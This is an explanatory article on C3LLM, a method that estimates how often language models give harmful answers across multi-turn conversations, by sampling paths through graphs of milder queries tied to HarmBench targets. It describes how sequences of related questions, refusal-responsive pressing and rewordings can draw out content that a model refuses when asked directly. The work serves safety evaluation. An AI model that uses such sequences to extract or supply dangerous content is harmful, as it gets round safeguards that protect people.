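# Estimating the Risk of Harmful Replies by Modelling Conversations as Paths Through Query Graphs

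## What a query graph is and what it estimates

A query graph is a collection of questions that a person might ask a language model, with links between questions that could plausibly follow one another in a conversation. To estimate how often a model gives dangerous answers, safety testers draw a random path through the graph, ask the model the questions on it in order, check each reply, and repeat with new paths. The share of conversations that contain a dangerous reply estimates the probability that a path drawn this way will produce one. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Amazon developed the method in a framework called C3LLM ("certifying catastrophic conversational risks in LLMs"), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

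### Why testers want a probability

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. To see how well the training worked, testers have usually written a fixed list of prompts, sent each one to the model and reported the fraction that drew a harmful answer. This takes little work, is easy to repeat and works fairly well for single questions. Conversations are harder to test because a model that refuses a question on its own will sometimes answer it after a few others. The tester therefore has to consider a very large number of possible sequences of questions.

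*Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind C3LLM, illustrates how few possible conversations a benchmark (a standard test set) covers. A benchmark of 20 scripted conversations with five questions each can expose at most 20 failures. But a user could arrange those 100 questions into 100⁵, or ten billion, five-question conversations, and about nine billion even if no question is repeated. A tester who finds three failures among the 20 scripts still doesn't know what would happen if one question were replaced or two were reordered. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds that popular test sets can end up in training data, in which case a good score may reflect familiarity with the questions.

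Other testers search for failures by rewriting prompts until the model produces a harmful reply. A success proves that the failure exists, which is useful to know, but doesn't show how often it occurs. Wang and colleagues hold that the space of conversations is so large that a tester can find a harmful one for any model. If they are right, knowing that a model can fail doesn't help in choosing between two models, but knowing how often each one fails still can.

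Random sampling makes the frequency measurable. A pollster can learn about a country from a thousand randomly chosen voters, and the size of the country hardly matters. In the same way, a tester can use fifty random conversations to estimate the frequency across ten billion, with a margin of error that depends on the fifty. The estimate applies to the distribution the tester sampled from, including its weights. Wang and colleagues interpret an estimate of at least 0.4 as meaning that at least four in ten of all the sequences can trigger a harmful answer. That holds only if every sequence is equally likely to be sampled. If the sampling favours some conversations, a small minority of all conversations could produce a rate of 0.4.

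### Conversation, target, judge and harm rate

A conversation is a series of alternating messages that the user begins. In a harmless example from *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo, 2024), the user asks for the capital of France, the model answers Paris, and the user then asks for "its" population. The last question makes no sense without the first. So the model has to receive the whole exchange so far at every turn (one query and the model's reply), and the same query can get different replies depending on what came before.

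The harmful target is the dangerous request being tested, such as one item from a published safety benchmark. The simulated user does not have to make this request outright. A judge, which may be a program, another language model or a person, reads each reply and returns 1 if it provides the harmful content requested in the target and 0 otherwise. The judge in C3LLM checks for one target at a time, so a reply that is objectionable in some other way can still score 0.

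Now let the tester fix a number of turns, *n*, and a distribution *D* over sequences of *n* queries, which means a rule that gives every possible sequence its probability. Write *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ for the queries, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ for the replies and *J* for the judge. Then

> harm rate = Pr [ *J*(*r*ᵢ) = 1 for at least one *i* from 1 to *n* ]
>
> where (*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ) comes from *D*, and *r*ᵢ is the model's reply to *q*ᵢ given all earlier queries and replies.

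A conversation counts as harmful if it contains at least one harmful reply, even if the model refuses everything afterwards. A conversation with five harmful replies counts the same as a conversation with one. The probability also accounts for randomness in the model, since most chat models pick their words partly at random and the same path can end differently on two runs. Some rules choose the next query based on the last reply, and for those, *D* has to describe queries and replies jointly.

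The tester chooses everything in the formula except the model: the target, the graph, the rule for choosing queries, the length and the judge. Together these choices make up a specification, and each specification has its own harm rate.

### An example with five queries

Suppose a bakery keeps the recipe for its bun glaze secret, and let the full recipe stand in for dangerous information. A tester has five queries:

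| Query | Question | Linked to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | When did the bakery open? | B |
| B | What kinds of bun does it sell? | A, C, D |
| C | How do bakers glaze a bun? | B, D |
| D | What goes into this bakery's glaze? | B, C, T |
| T | How much of each ingredient, and in what order? | D |

Links run in both directions. A path follows links and never visits the same query twice. For example, A, B, D, T is a path, but A, C, T is not because no link connects A to C or C to T.

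The imaginary model's only weakness is that it gives away the recipe when the user asks T at some point after D. If the user opens with T, the model declines. If the user asks D and stops there, the model mentions sugar and butter, and the judge returns 0. Other queries between D and T make no difference. The conversation A, B, D, T therefore ends in a harmful reply, while T, D, C, B contains both queries and stays harmless. The sequence D, A, T also produces the recipe, but it is not a path, so a tester who only follows links will never try it.

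A tester who sent the five queries separately, each in a new conversation, would give this model a perfect score.

### Where the method came from

C3LLM grew out of two earlier projects, neither of which dealt with conversations. Isha Chaudhary and Gagandeep Singh of Illinois worked on all three.

One of them, LLMCert-B, is the bias study by Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues. It estimates how often a model treats demographic groups alike. Each test case is a small set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. The testers put the same random prefix in front of each prompt, collect the replies and run a bias detector over them. They tried three kinds of prefix: random strings of tokens (the word fragments that models read), random mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts that people wrote to get round safety training), and jailbreaks with small random changes to the model's numerical representation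 of them. The result is a range for the probability that a random set of prompts gets unbiased replies. The researchers call this certification, a term from work that proves a neural network correct for every input in some region. Their certification is statistical, and they say it describes average-case behaviour because their prefixes are not provably the worst ones.

The graphs come from *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024), later published as *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026). A knowledge graph stores facts as nodes and labelled links, such as a drug and a disease joined by "treats". The researchers' program picks a random piece of the graph, often a path, and turns it into one question whose answer is at the end. It adds background text to the prompt, some of it meant to distract, and shuffles the order. The researchers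 then estimate how often the model answers correctly. A medical test in *Lumos* (2025), for example, picks a drug at random, then a disease it treats, then a disease for which doctors should avoid it. It asks the model which of four drugs fits both descriptions.

Like the knowledge-graph method, C3LLM uses random paths through a graph, but the nodes of its query graph are prompts rather than things in the world. A path is therefore a conversation, whereas a whole path through a knowledge graph goes into one prompt. Wang and colleagues first posted the method in October 2025 as C3LLM and called it QRLLM in a later revision of their paper.

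A tester picks a harmful target and collects queries that relate to it but sound milder. A program links queries whose meanings are close. The tester sets a path length and a transition rule, which gives the probability of choosing each possible next query, and the program draws a path. The model receives the queries one at a time with the full history, the judge labels each reply, and the conversation counts as harmful if any label is 1. The tester repeats this with independent draws, fifty per specification in C3LLM, and turns the number of harmful conversations into a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation between draws. Wang and colleagues did this for six models and found large differences between them.

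### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The harm rate measures how often the model fails under a given distribution. It depends on the distribution as well as the model, so it means little without its specification. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that changing the procedure, scoring rule or sampling of any safety test changes the result, even though the model stays the same. In the bakery example, deleting the link between D and T would leave the model's weakness in place, but no path of two or more queries would reach T, and a tester who follows links would find nothing.

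The harm rate from a query graph doesn't estimate how often a model fails for ordinary users, because that would require knowing what users actually ask. Wang and colleagues link queries by similarity of meaning, not by logs of what people type next. Their paths, which they describe as "natural conversational flows", probably do read more naturally than the same queries in random order. The query set is also deliberately unrepresentative, since every query in it relates to a dangerous request that most users never come near. A harm rate of 0.3 therefore does not mean that three in ten users will receive dangerous instructions. Kaur lists test inputs that represent real use among the minimum conditions for inferring anything about deployment from a test.

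In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI's researchers estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. They sample users' real conversations with a model already in service, stop each one after a user's message, let the new model write the next reply, and count the misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they tried this on four GPT-5 series models with about 1.3 million conversations, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed their predictions before they could look at real usage. Where the frequency of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the paper reports substantially better predictions than the baselines, one of which was a set of deliberately challenging prompts. However, the earlier replies in each simulated conversation come from the older model, whereas in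 a query-graph test the model under test writes all of its own.

Ordinary traffic is also a poor place to look for very rare harms. By Kaur's calculation, a tester needs 299 trials with no harmful reply to rule out a harm rate of 1% with a 5% risk of error, and a harm one-tenth as common requires about ten times as many. This is a good reason to weight the query set toward queries likely to draw harmful replies, as long as nobody reads the result as a forecast of harm in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents its simulation as a complement to red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

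*Can a determined attacker make it fail?* A low harm rate does not rule this out, because an attacker need not draw queries at random. Anyone who notices that D followed by T works on the bakery model can get the recipe every time. *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, C3LLM's account for general readers, criticises benchmarks for offering no confidence bounds on "worst-case conversational risks", but C3LLM itself only bounds an average over the conversations that the tester chose to sample. A high harm rate shows that attackers need little skill, because random paths often succeed, but a low rate tells us much less about attackers. Kaur calculates that one reproducible example is strong evidence that a model can produce a harmful output, whereas finding none barely changes the odds when the harm is rare, even after a great many tests.

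Attackers can try repeatedly, but the harm rate of a query graph is a rate per conversation and doesn't by itself account for how many conversations an attacker will hold. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new attack and 0.31 for an older one. The study used the most promising of 392 replies to each prompt for the new attack, but only one reply per prompt for the older attack. A prompt that works one time in a hundred has a 0.98 probability of working at least once in 392 tries, so much of the gap could come from the difference in the number of tries.

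How fast the danger grows with repeated attempts depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for AI agents on multi-stage tasks. If a task has four stages, with ten failed test runs at each, and every failure sends the agent back to the start, the results support a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that success rates in the test are at least as high as those in real use, which the test does not check.

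## Building the query graph

The tester builds the query graph before sending any messages to the model under test. The tester first chooses a harmful target and collects milder queries on the same subject, then removes duplicates, converts each query into a vector, links the pairs whose vectors are moderately close, and marks the queries that lie near the target. Later in the procedure, the tester can sample only conversations that this graph contains.

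### Targets and queries

Wang and colleagues took their targets from HarmBench, a public collection of dangerous requests for testing language models. Their main evaluation covers 68 scenarios, 28 from HarmBench's chemical and biological category and 40 from cybercrime. Each scenario has one target and its own graph. They also ran a smaller test on a third category, illegal activities.

Three language models (Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large) write questions that relate to the target but sound less harmful. The target itself stays out of the graph because Wang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a user to ask for it outright in a long conversation. Each model proposes ten starting points connected with the subject, such as a person or a book, and writes five questions about each. For the bakery in the earlier example, a starting point might be the founder, with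 questions about her training and her best-known buns. Together, the models produce 150 questions per scenario. The researchers remove duplicates and randomly keep 20 starting points, which leaves 100 queries.

Duplicates distort the result because C3LLM usually picks with equal probability among the available queries, so a question that appears in three wordings gets about three times the weight. If the bakery set held three versions of T, they would make up three of seven queries instead of one of five. A search for identical text won't find reworded duplicates. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) describes an interviewing program that compares each new follow-up question with those it has already asked. The program rejected 221 of 3,690 questions, or 6%, mostly because they repeated an earlier question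 in other words. For example, a question about the privacy risks employees face when they use public chatbots and one about the data-protection problems staff might have with the same tools counted as duplicates. A question about how to reduce those risks passed the check.

### From wording to links

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. C3LLM uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public encoder with 22.7 million parameters that produces 384 numbers per text. *A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics* (2025) notes that it cuts off text after 256 tokens, which is enough for a single question.

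Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

> sim(*u*, *v*) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The formula multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1, with 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For instance, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. People usually use this formula for search. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, applies it with the same encoder to find the sentences in a document that are relevant to a user's question.

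C3LLM compares every pair of queries (4,950 pairs for 100 queries) and links two queries when their similarity is above 0.4 and below 0.8. The target set contains the queries whose similarity to the target is in the same range, and the target-endpoint path rule draws the last query of a conversation from this set. Wang and colleagues call these queries "highly similar" to the target, but the minimum similarity is only 0.4, the same as for any two linked queries.

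### What the thresholds do

The lower threshold keeps simulated users from jumping to an unrelated subject, and the upper one keeps them from asking nearly the same question twice in a row. Changing either threshold also changes how often a path reaches a dead end, a query with no unused neighbour. C3LLM leaves out paths that stop before the required length.

| Change | Links | Dead ends | Neighbouring queries |
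| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the lower threshold | Fewer | More likely | More closely related |
| Reduce the lower threshold | More | Less likely | More changes of subject |
| Raise the upper threshold | More | Less likely | More near-repetitions |
| Reduce the upper threshold | Fewer | More likely | Fewer near-repetitions |

Both thresholds apply only to adjacent queries. A path can therefore go from a question to a related one and then to a rewording of the first. It can also drift, since two queries that each have a similarity of 0.4 to a third can in principle have a similarity as low as −0.68 to each other. Real questions on one subject will rarely be that dissimilar, but *Lumos* goes too far in stating that paths ensure a coherent conversation, because the links guarantee only that each question resembles the previous one.

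Whether 0.4 and 0.8 are sensible cutoffs depends on how similar the queries are. *Semantic Caching of Contextual Summaries for Efficient Question-Answering with Language Models* (2025) measured the similarity between pairs of questions that people had asked about the same document, using two encoders, one of them all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The mean similarity was 0.74, the median 0.76 and the standard deviation 0.18. In a query set like that, a cutoff at 0.8 would remove many of the links and a cutoff at 0.4 would remove very few. C3LLM's queries cover twenty people and books per scenario, so they are probably less alike, but a tester should plot the similarities before using the same cutoffs.

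The upper threshold also rests on the assumption that two questions scoring above it are more or less the same. Developers of semantic caches, which save money by reusing a stored answer when a new question closely resembles an old one, make the same assumption. With a threshold of 0.80, *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) found an error rate of 11.4% on chatbot prompts and 34.3% on search queries. At 0.99, the rates were still 2.68% and 1.37%. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains why tuning the threshold can't fully solve this. Adding a condition to a question can change the correct answer while hardly changing the vector, and if a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, any threshold that admits the right match also admits the wrong one.

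The upper similarity threshold may delete links between questions that look alike but get very different replies. A model might refuse to list the ingredients of a glaze, then answer when the user asks for them by weight. Rewording a refused question slightly is one of the first things a real person would try, but the simulated conversations may never include it.

### A missing link in the bakery example

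A tester who follows links misses the bakery model's weakness if the graph has no link between D ("What goes into this bakery's glaze?") and T ("How much of each ingredient, and in what order?"). C3LLM's thresholds exclude that link if the similarity between the two queries is below 0.4. This could easily happen, since D mentions the bakery and the glaze, while T mentions neither. The encoder processes T without D, which gives a reader the context to understand what T is about.

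With the link, the graph contains ten paths of four queries. Three of them produce the recipe: A, B, D, T; B, C, D, T; and C, B, D, T. Without the link, only four paths remain: A, B, C, D; A, B, D, C; and the reverse of each. None of them includes T. Under the free-endpoint path rule, the tester picks the last query from the whole graph and then works back to the first. If the tester picks T, no query can come before it, and C3LLM's procedure excludes that draw. The harm rate is therefore exactly zero, whatever probabilities the tester assigns to the remaining links.

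Sampling more conversations would make matters worse, in a sense. Every one would come back harmless, and the confidence interval would shrink towards zero.

### How far the published robustness tests reach

Wang and colleagues ran ablations, changing one setting at a time. They tried upper thresholds of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 with the lower threshold fixed at 0.4, and lower thresholds of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 with the upper threshold fixed at 0.8. They report that the bounds did not change significantly. Varying the size of the query set from 50 to 150 had only a modest effect.

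This is mildly reassuring, but both tests used a single scenario, picked at random, and only the target-endpoint path rule. The set-size test covered five models, while the threshold test covered only Llama-3.3-70B. The thresholds define both the links and the target set, so changing them should change which queries can come last as well as which are linked. If these two changes affect the results in opposite directions, they could cancel out.

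The tests could also miss fairly large differences. When Wang and colleagues repeated one specification ten times with Llama, the median interval ran from 0.462 to 0.745, which corresponds to a harm rate of about 0.6. At that rate, with 50 conversations per setting, two estimates must differ by about 0.19 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. So the threshold test rules out dramatic effects in this scenario but provides little evidence about moderate ones.

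Llama's high harm rate is another reason for caution. If most paths lead to a harmful reply, many will still do so after some links are removed. The bakery model is at the other extreme because its only weakness depends on one link. A model that rarely fails may be closer to the bakery model, and this is also the kind of model for which developers would most like to trust a low risk estimate.

### Does similarity predict the next question?

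*How catastrophic is your LLM?* states that the graph "approximates plausible conversational transitions". This claim has some support from *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of what users think while they chat with language models, which found relatively small shifts in meaning between a user's consecutive messages. However, messages from one conversation would probably be similar in meaning in any order, so the finding supports using similarity as a rough filter but doesn't show that similarity can identify the next question.

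*OnePred* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) used logs of real conversations to study directly what users ask next. After a first clean-up of two public collections, a language model classified about 80% of the remaining conversations as unpredictable, often because the user jumped to a new topic or brought in private information. In the conversations that the study kept, just over half of the moves went deeper into the same topic, which similarity links should capture. In about 40%, the user either reused the previous answer, for example by turning it into a new document, or shifted to an associated topic. Even on the predictable conversations, with three guesses, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the user's intention only 38% of the time. A query graph only has to include reasonable possibilities, not predict what a particular user will ask, but these figures suggest that it leaves out many ordinary changes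 of direction.

For *Sim4IA-Bench*, Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) grouped entries in an academic search engine's logs into sessions. They used C3LLM's encoder and required a similarity of only 0.1 between queries close together in time, and then two people checked every session. They don't report how many real follow-ups fell between 0.1 and 0.4, but they evidently thought a threshold of 0.4 was unnecessary. Search queries are shorter than chat messages, so the two settings are only loosely comparable.

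The omission matters for safety because Wang and colleagues observed that models were more likely to answer a harmful query when other questions surrounded it, even if those questions were not directly related to it. Linking queries by similarity makes such digressions less common.

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so every path in the graph also exists in reverse. Five of the ten bakery paths are the other five reversed, and T, D, B, A is as valid as A, B, D, T, even though few people would ask for quantities before asking about ingredients. C3LLM's generators produce a sequence of five questions for each starting point, and Wang and colleagues send these sequences in order as a baseline test, but the graph doesn't preserve that order.

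*Imagination is All You Need!* (2022) trained an encoder on dialogues so that two utterances score higher in the right order than in the wrong one, with scores that fall as the utterances get further apart. The average scores were well short of the training targets. *DialFork* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) represents order more directly. It groups utterances by their function in the conversation, counts how often one group follows another, and uses the counts as weights on one-way links. The nodes of its graph are steps in a conversation rather than individual questions, and the method needs transcripts, which may be hard to find for dangerous subjects.

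Standard encoders also capture a sentence's topic much better than its function. On a set of customer-service conversations, *Dialog2Flow* (2024) found that a Sentence-BERT encoder, from the same family as C3LLM's, gave pairs of utterances an average similarity of 0.440 when they had the same function and 0.404 when they had different functions. Burdisso and colleagues found that comparing how dialogues unfold worked better than comparing their content with each of seven encoders. Their dialogues came from two language-model agents following fixed procedures such as booking an appointment, so the advantage may be smaller in free conversation.

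**Dependence on earlier answers.** Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that only 36.4% of user turns in real multi-turn conversations were self-contained. The others relied to some degree on what came before. Interviews between people show a similar pattern. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025), 75 of 146 follow-up questions needed at least one earlier turn to make sense.

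For such questions, an encoder that reads each query alone may miss a natural link, as with D and T. It may also put a question into a path where the thing it refers to never came up. One of C3LLM's queries asks about the characters in a fictional narrative, and when the researchers sent it by itself, Llama replied that there was no narrative yet. Including such a question without its background wastes a turn, which probably lowers the harm rate.

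A tester can rewrite every query so that it stands alone. T would become "How much of each ingredient goes into this bakery's glaze, and in what order?" This would bring T much closer to D, perhaps so close that the upper threshold would remove the link instead.

### Questions that the generators never wrote

Even perfect links can only connect queries in the set. A confidence interval accounts for the randomness of sampling paths, but not for queries that no generator proposed. Pollsters have the same problem when they sample from a telephone directory and miss everyone who isn't listed.

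The generated questions may leave gaps in the graph. In *From Superficial to Deep* (2025), five human raters compared follow-up questions from several models and found that all of them stayed relevant. But questions from a system that also drew on a knowledge graph scored at least 18% higher for complexity, and the researchers concluded that language models alone struggle to vary how they ask questions. Kruff and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated users lacked the natural variation of real ones. Using three generators helps, though they may miss the same questions if they learned from much of the same text. A generator's safety training could also make it avoid the questions closest to the target.

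The set-size ablation doesn't settle this. Three models with ten starting points each and five questions per starting point give 150 queries, so the largest set tested was no bigger than the pool before deduplication. More questions from the same generators would mostly add detail to subjects already covered.

Wang and colleagues also tested two of the generators, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large, and found them to be the riskiest models. These two may be less safe, or a model might be more willing to answer questions written in its own style. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

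### Checks before sampling

Several checks can find these problems, and most of them cost little compared with running the conversations.

A tester should first look at the graph's connected components, which are groups of queries connected by links, either directly or through other queries. Deleting D–T splits the bakery graph into two components, one with A, B, C and D and the other with only T. Under the path rules, a component with fewer queries than the path length contributes no paths, so the tester should list its queries and decide whether they matter. The tester should also check whether the components match the generators' starting points. Questions about the same person share a name, which may make their vectors more similar. In that case, a five-query path might do little more than reorder five questions about one person.

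The degree of a query is its number of links. A query with one link can only come first or last on a path, because a path can't return along the link it just followed. T has only one link even in the intact bakery graph. Queries with very many links appear on many paths and can dominate the estimate. Plotting the degrees will show both problems. A tester should look at the target set separately, because the target-endpoint path rule depends on it.

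Then people should read some real paths mixed with shuffled copies, without knowing which is which, and rate how natural each conversation seems. If the two kinds get similar ratings, the links aren't adding realism. People can be quite good at this kind of judgement. In the study by Burdisso and colleagues, 30 annotators scored dialogues out of 100 for following the intended procedure. They gave intact dialogues an average of 94, and gave 14 to those in which the agent had ignored the procedure from the start.

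Rebuilding the graph with other generators and another encoder, then repeating the test, is the most informative check but takes the most resources. The tester should keep the target, transition rule, length and judge the same. Encoders spread their scores differently, so choosing new thresholds that give about the same number of links makes more sense than reusing 0.4 and 0.8. The rebuild should cover several targets, including at least one model with a low harm rate, and use enough conversations to detect a moderate difference. If the harm rate changes by more than chance would explain, the tester should report the results for both graphs.

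## Choosing the transition rule

The graph determines which queries can follow one another, and the transition rule determines how often each one does. C3LLM has four rules, and the harm rate can differ greatly between them.

### What the program has to remember

A Markov process is a random sequence of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. In a simple dice game, for example, where a piece can land next depends on its current position, not on how it got there.

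Wang and colleagues define a state as a pair (*v*, *S*), where *v* is the current query and *S* is the set of queries used so far, including *v*. The state includes *S* because a path never visits the same query twice, so the next options depend on which queries have been used. In the bakery graph, a simulated user who has asked B and then D is in state (D, {B, D}) and can move to C or T. A user who has asked C and then D is in state (D, {C, D}) and can move to B or T. *S* doesn't record the order of the earlier queries, since order doesn't affect which ones remain. When no unused neighbour is left, the process enters a terminal state and stays there.

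### The four rules

Write *V* for the whole set of queries, *N*(*v*) for the queries linked to *v*, and *X*∖*S* for the members of a set *X* that the program has not used yet. Vertical bars around a set stand for its size. The general definitions allow any probabilities over the available queries, but C3LLM's experiments give the available queries equal probabilities unless the rule itself weights them. The probability of moving from the state (*v*, *S*) to an available query *w* is then:

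> Random-node rule: 1 / |*V*∖*S*|, for any unused *w*
>
> Free-endpoint and target-endpoint path rules: 1 / |*N*(*v*)∖*S*|, for any unused neighbour *w*
>
> Refusal-responsive rule: λ(*w*) / (sum of λ(*u*) over all *u* in *N*(*v*)∖*S*), for any unused neighbour *w*

Here λ is a weight that depends on whether the model refused. The two path rules differ only in the last query of the conversation. The free-endpoint rule picks it from all of *V*, and the target-endpoint rule picks it from the target set.

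C3LLM draws the random-node and refusal-responsive sequences forwards, from the first query to the last. The refusal-responsive rule has to run forwards because it needs a reply before it can choose the next query. C3LLM draws both kinds of path backwards, which makes it easy to control where a conversation ends, but the model still receives the queries in the normal order.

For a conversation *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ, let *S*ᵢ be the set of queries from *q*₁ to *q*ᵢ, and *U*ᵢ the set from *q*ᵢ to *q*ₙ. The probability of the whole sequence is a product of single steps:

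> Forwards: μ(*q*₁) × Pr(*q*₂ | *q*₁, *S*₁) × … × Pr(*q*ₙ | *q*ₙ₋₁, *S*ₙ₋₁) / *Z*
>
> Backwards: ν(*q*ₙ) × Pr(*q*ₙ₋₁ | *q*ₙ, *U*ₙ) × … × Pr(*q*₁ | *q*₂, *U*₂) / *Z*

The functions μ and ν give the probability of the query drawn first. *Z* is the total probability of all walks that reach *n* queries. Some walks reach a dead end before that, so the products for complete sequences can add up to less than 1, and dividing by *Z* makes them add up to 1.

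### Three turns at the bakery

The imaginary bakery model gives away its recipe whenever T comes at some point after D. Under the random-node rule, a three-turn conversation has 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 equally likely sequences. A harmful sequence contains D, a later T and one other query. That query can be A, B or C, and it can come before, between or after D and T. There are therefore 3 × 3 = 9 harmful sequences, and the harm rate is 9/60, or 15%.

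Under the free-endpoint path rule, each query has a one-in-five chance of being drawn as the last.

| Last query | Possible paths, in the order asked | Probability of the recipe | Probability of a dead end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | C, B, A; D, B, A | 0 | 0 |
| B | D, C, B; C, D, B; T, D, B | 0 | 1/15 |
| C | A, B, C; D, B, C; B, D, C; T, D, C | 0 | 0 |
| D | A, B, D; C, B, D; B, C, D | 0 | 1/15 |
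| T | B, D, T; C, D, T | 1/5 | 0 |

The program reaches a dead end when the last query is B and it puts A before B, because A has no other neighbour. This happens with probability 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/15. It also reaches a dead end, with the same probability, when the last query is D and it puts T before D. Dead ends therefore make up 2/15 of all draws, and *Z* is 13/15. The recipe comes up in 1/5 of all draws, so the harm rate among complete conversations is 1/5 divided by 13/15, which is 3/13 or about 23%.

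Now suppose that the target set contains only D and T. Half the draws end in T, and all of those produce the recipe, because only D can come just before T. The other half end in D, and a third of them hit the dead end. Excluding those leaves 5/6 of the draws, so the harm rate is 1/2 divided by 5/6, or 60%.

The same model therefore has a harm rate of 15%, 23% or 60%, depending on the rule.

Equal probabilities at each step don't make all paths equally likely. The path B, D, T comes up three times as often as C, D, B. If the program instead picked one of the 14 paths with equal probability, the rate would be 14%, because two of them are harmful.

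### Dead ends and the direction of drawing

C3LLM's formula corresponds to discarding the whole walk when it gets stuck and drawing a new last query. Keeping the last query and trying another one before it would change the distribution, because last queries that often lead to dead ends would no longer lose any of their share. In the bakery example, this would bring the free-endpoint rate back to 20% and the target-endpoint rate to 50%.

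A tester can check how much this matters by counting the discarded draws. If the program discards 1% of all draws, including the discarded ones can't change the harm rate by more than one percentage point. In the bakery example, the program discards a large share of the free-endpoint draws, 13%. A graph with a hundred queries and many links may have hardly any dead ends.

The direction of drawing can matter more. *Lumos*, which describes a programming language for tests of this kind, includes a program for C3LLM's path rule and presents it as an encoding of C3LLM's specification, but the program draws the first query first. With equal weights at every step, the probability of the recipe at the bakery is then only 1/12, or 9.6% after discarding dead ends. A forward walk has to start at B or C, then move by chance to D and then to T, whereas a backward walk from T can only go to D. On this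 graph, the program would report less than half of the harm rate.

A forward walk can also discard evidence of harm. If it begins with D and moves to T, the model reveals the recipe on the second turn. T has no other neighbour, so the conversation stops there, and C3LLM's formula excludes it for being too short. Counting short conversations would raise the forward rate from 9.6% to 15%. In *Lumos*, drawing from an empty set returns an error, so a programmer has to decide how to handle these conversations. Counting them seems better to me when a harmful reply has already occurred, but the specification should then read "up to *n* turns".

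### Reacting to refusals

The refusal-responsive rule imitates a user who presses on after an answer and backs off after a refusal. The program takes these steps:

1. It draws the first query from the whole set and sends it to the model.
2. It checks whether the model refused.
3. It divides the unused neighbours into those at least as similar to the harmful target as the current query and those less similar.
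4. After an answer, it gives each query in the more similar group a weight of 2.5 and each of the others a weight of 1. After a refusal, it swaps the weights.
5. It divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, draws the next query with the resulting probabilities, and goes back to step 2.

Suppose queries A, B, C, D and T are listed in order of increasing similarity to the target. A simulated user starts with B and gets an answer. C and D then each have a weight of 2.5 and A has a weight of 1, so the probabilities for the next query are 42% each for C and D and 17% for A. If the model had refused B, the probabilities would be 56% for A and 22% each for C and D.

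After an answer, the 2.5 to 1 weighting applies to individual queries, not to the two groups, so the user can still be more likely to move away from the target than closer to it. If two unused neighbours are closer to the target and eight are further away, the closer ones have a combined weight of 5 against 8, and the chance of moving closer is 38%. Such an imbalance is likely near the target, where few queries are closer still.

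Similarity is also an imperfect guide to danger. "Why does the bakery keep its glaze recipe secret?" is probably very similar to a request for the recipe, but answering it doesn't reveal the recipe.

*Lumos* describes the same rule as a strict switch. After an answer the next query must be more similar to the target, and after a refusal it must be less similar. The user who got an answer to B could never go back to A. For the bakery model at three turns, after discarding dead ends, the choice of weights has this effect:

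| Weighting, drawn forwards | Harm rate |
| --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 9.6% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 14% |
| 2.5 to 1 | 19% |
| 3.5 to 1 | 22% |
| Strict switch | 50% |

Wang and colleagues varied the ratio from 1.5 to 3.5 on a single scenario with five models. The bounds changed only moderately and were typically highest at ratios between 2 and 3, so the team concluded that a balanced setting works best. The evidence for a best setting is weak. Three of the five ratios they tried lie between 2 and 3, so chance alone would put the highest value there three times in five. The strict switch more than doubles the bakery rate, but the rates across these ratios differ by only eight points, which is too little to detect reliably with 50 conversations per setting.

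The ablation also omits equal weights, which would show whether reacting to the model makes any difference. Comparing the rule with C3LLM's other path rules doesn't show this, because those rules run backwards. In the bakery example, the 2.5 to 1 weighting doubles the rate of a forward walk, but the rate is still below the free-endpoint rule's 23%.

Refusals may not affect the walk often. In C3LLM's samples, gpt-oss-120b refused roughly 20% of queries and Claude-Sonnet-4 about 15%. A five-turn conversation has four transitions, so at those rates, on average, fewer than one would follow a refusal. After other replies, the rule favours queries closer to the target.

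### Which reply counts as a refusal

C3LLM's formula for refusal treats the model's reply as depending only on the current query. Elsewhere in the paper, each reply is a function of both the query and the conversation so far. The paper's verbal description of the rule, in which the attacker adapts to the model's responses, also suggests that the formula should include the earlier turns.

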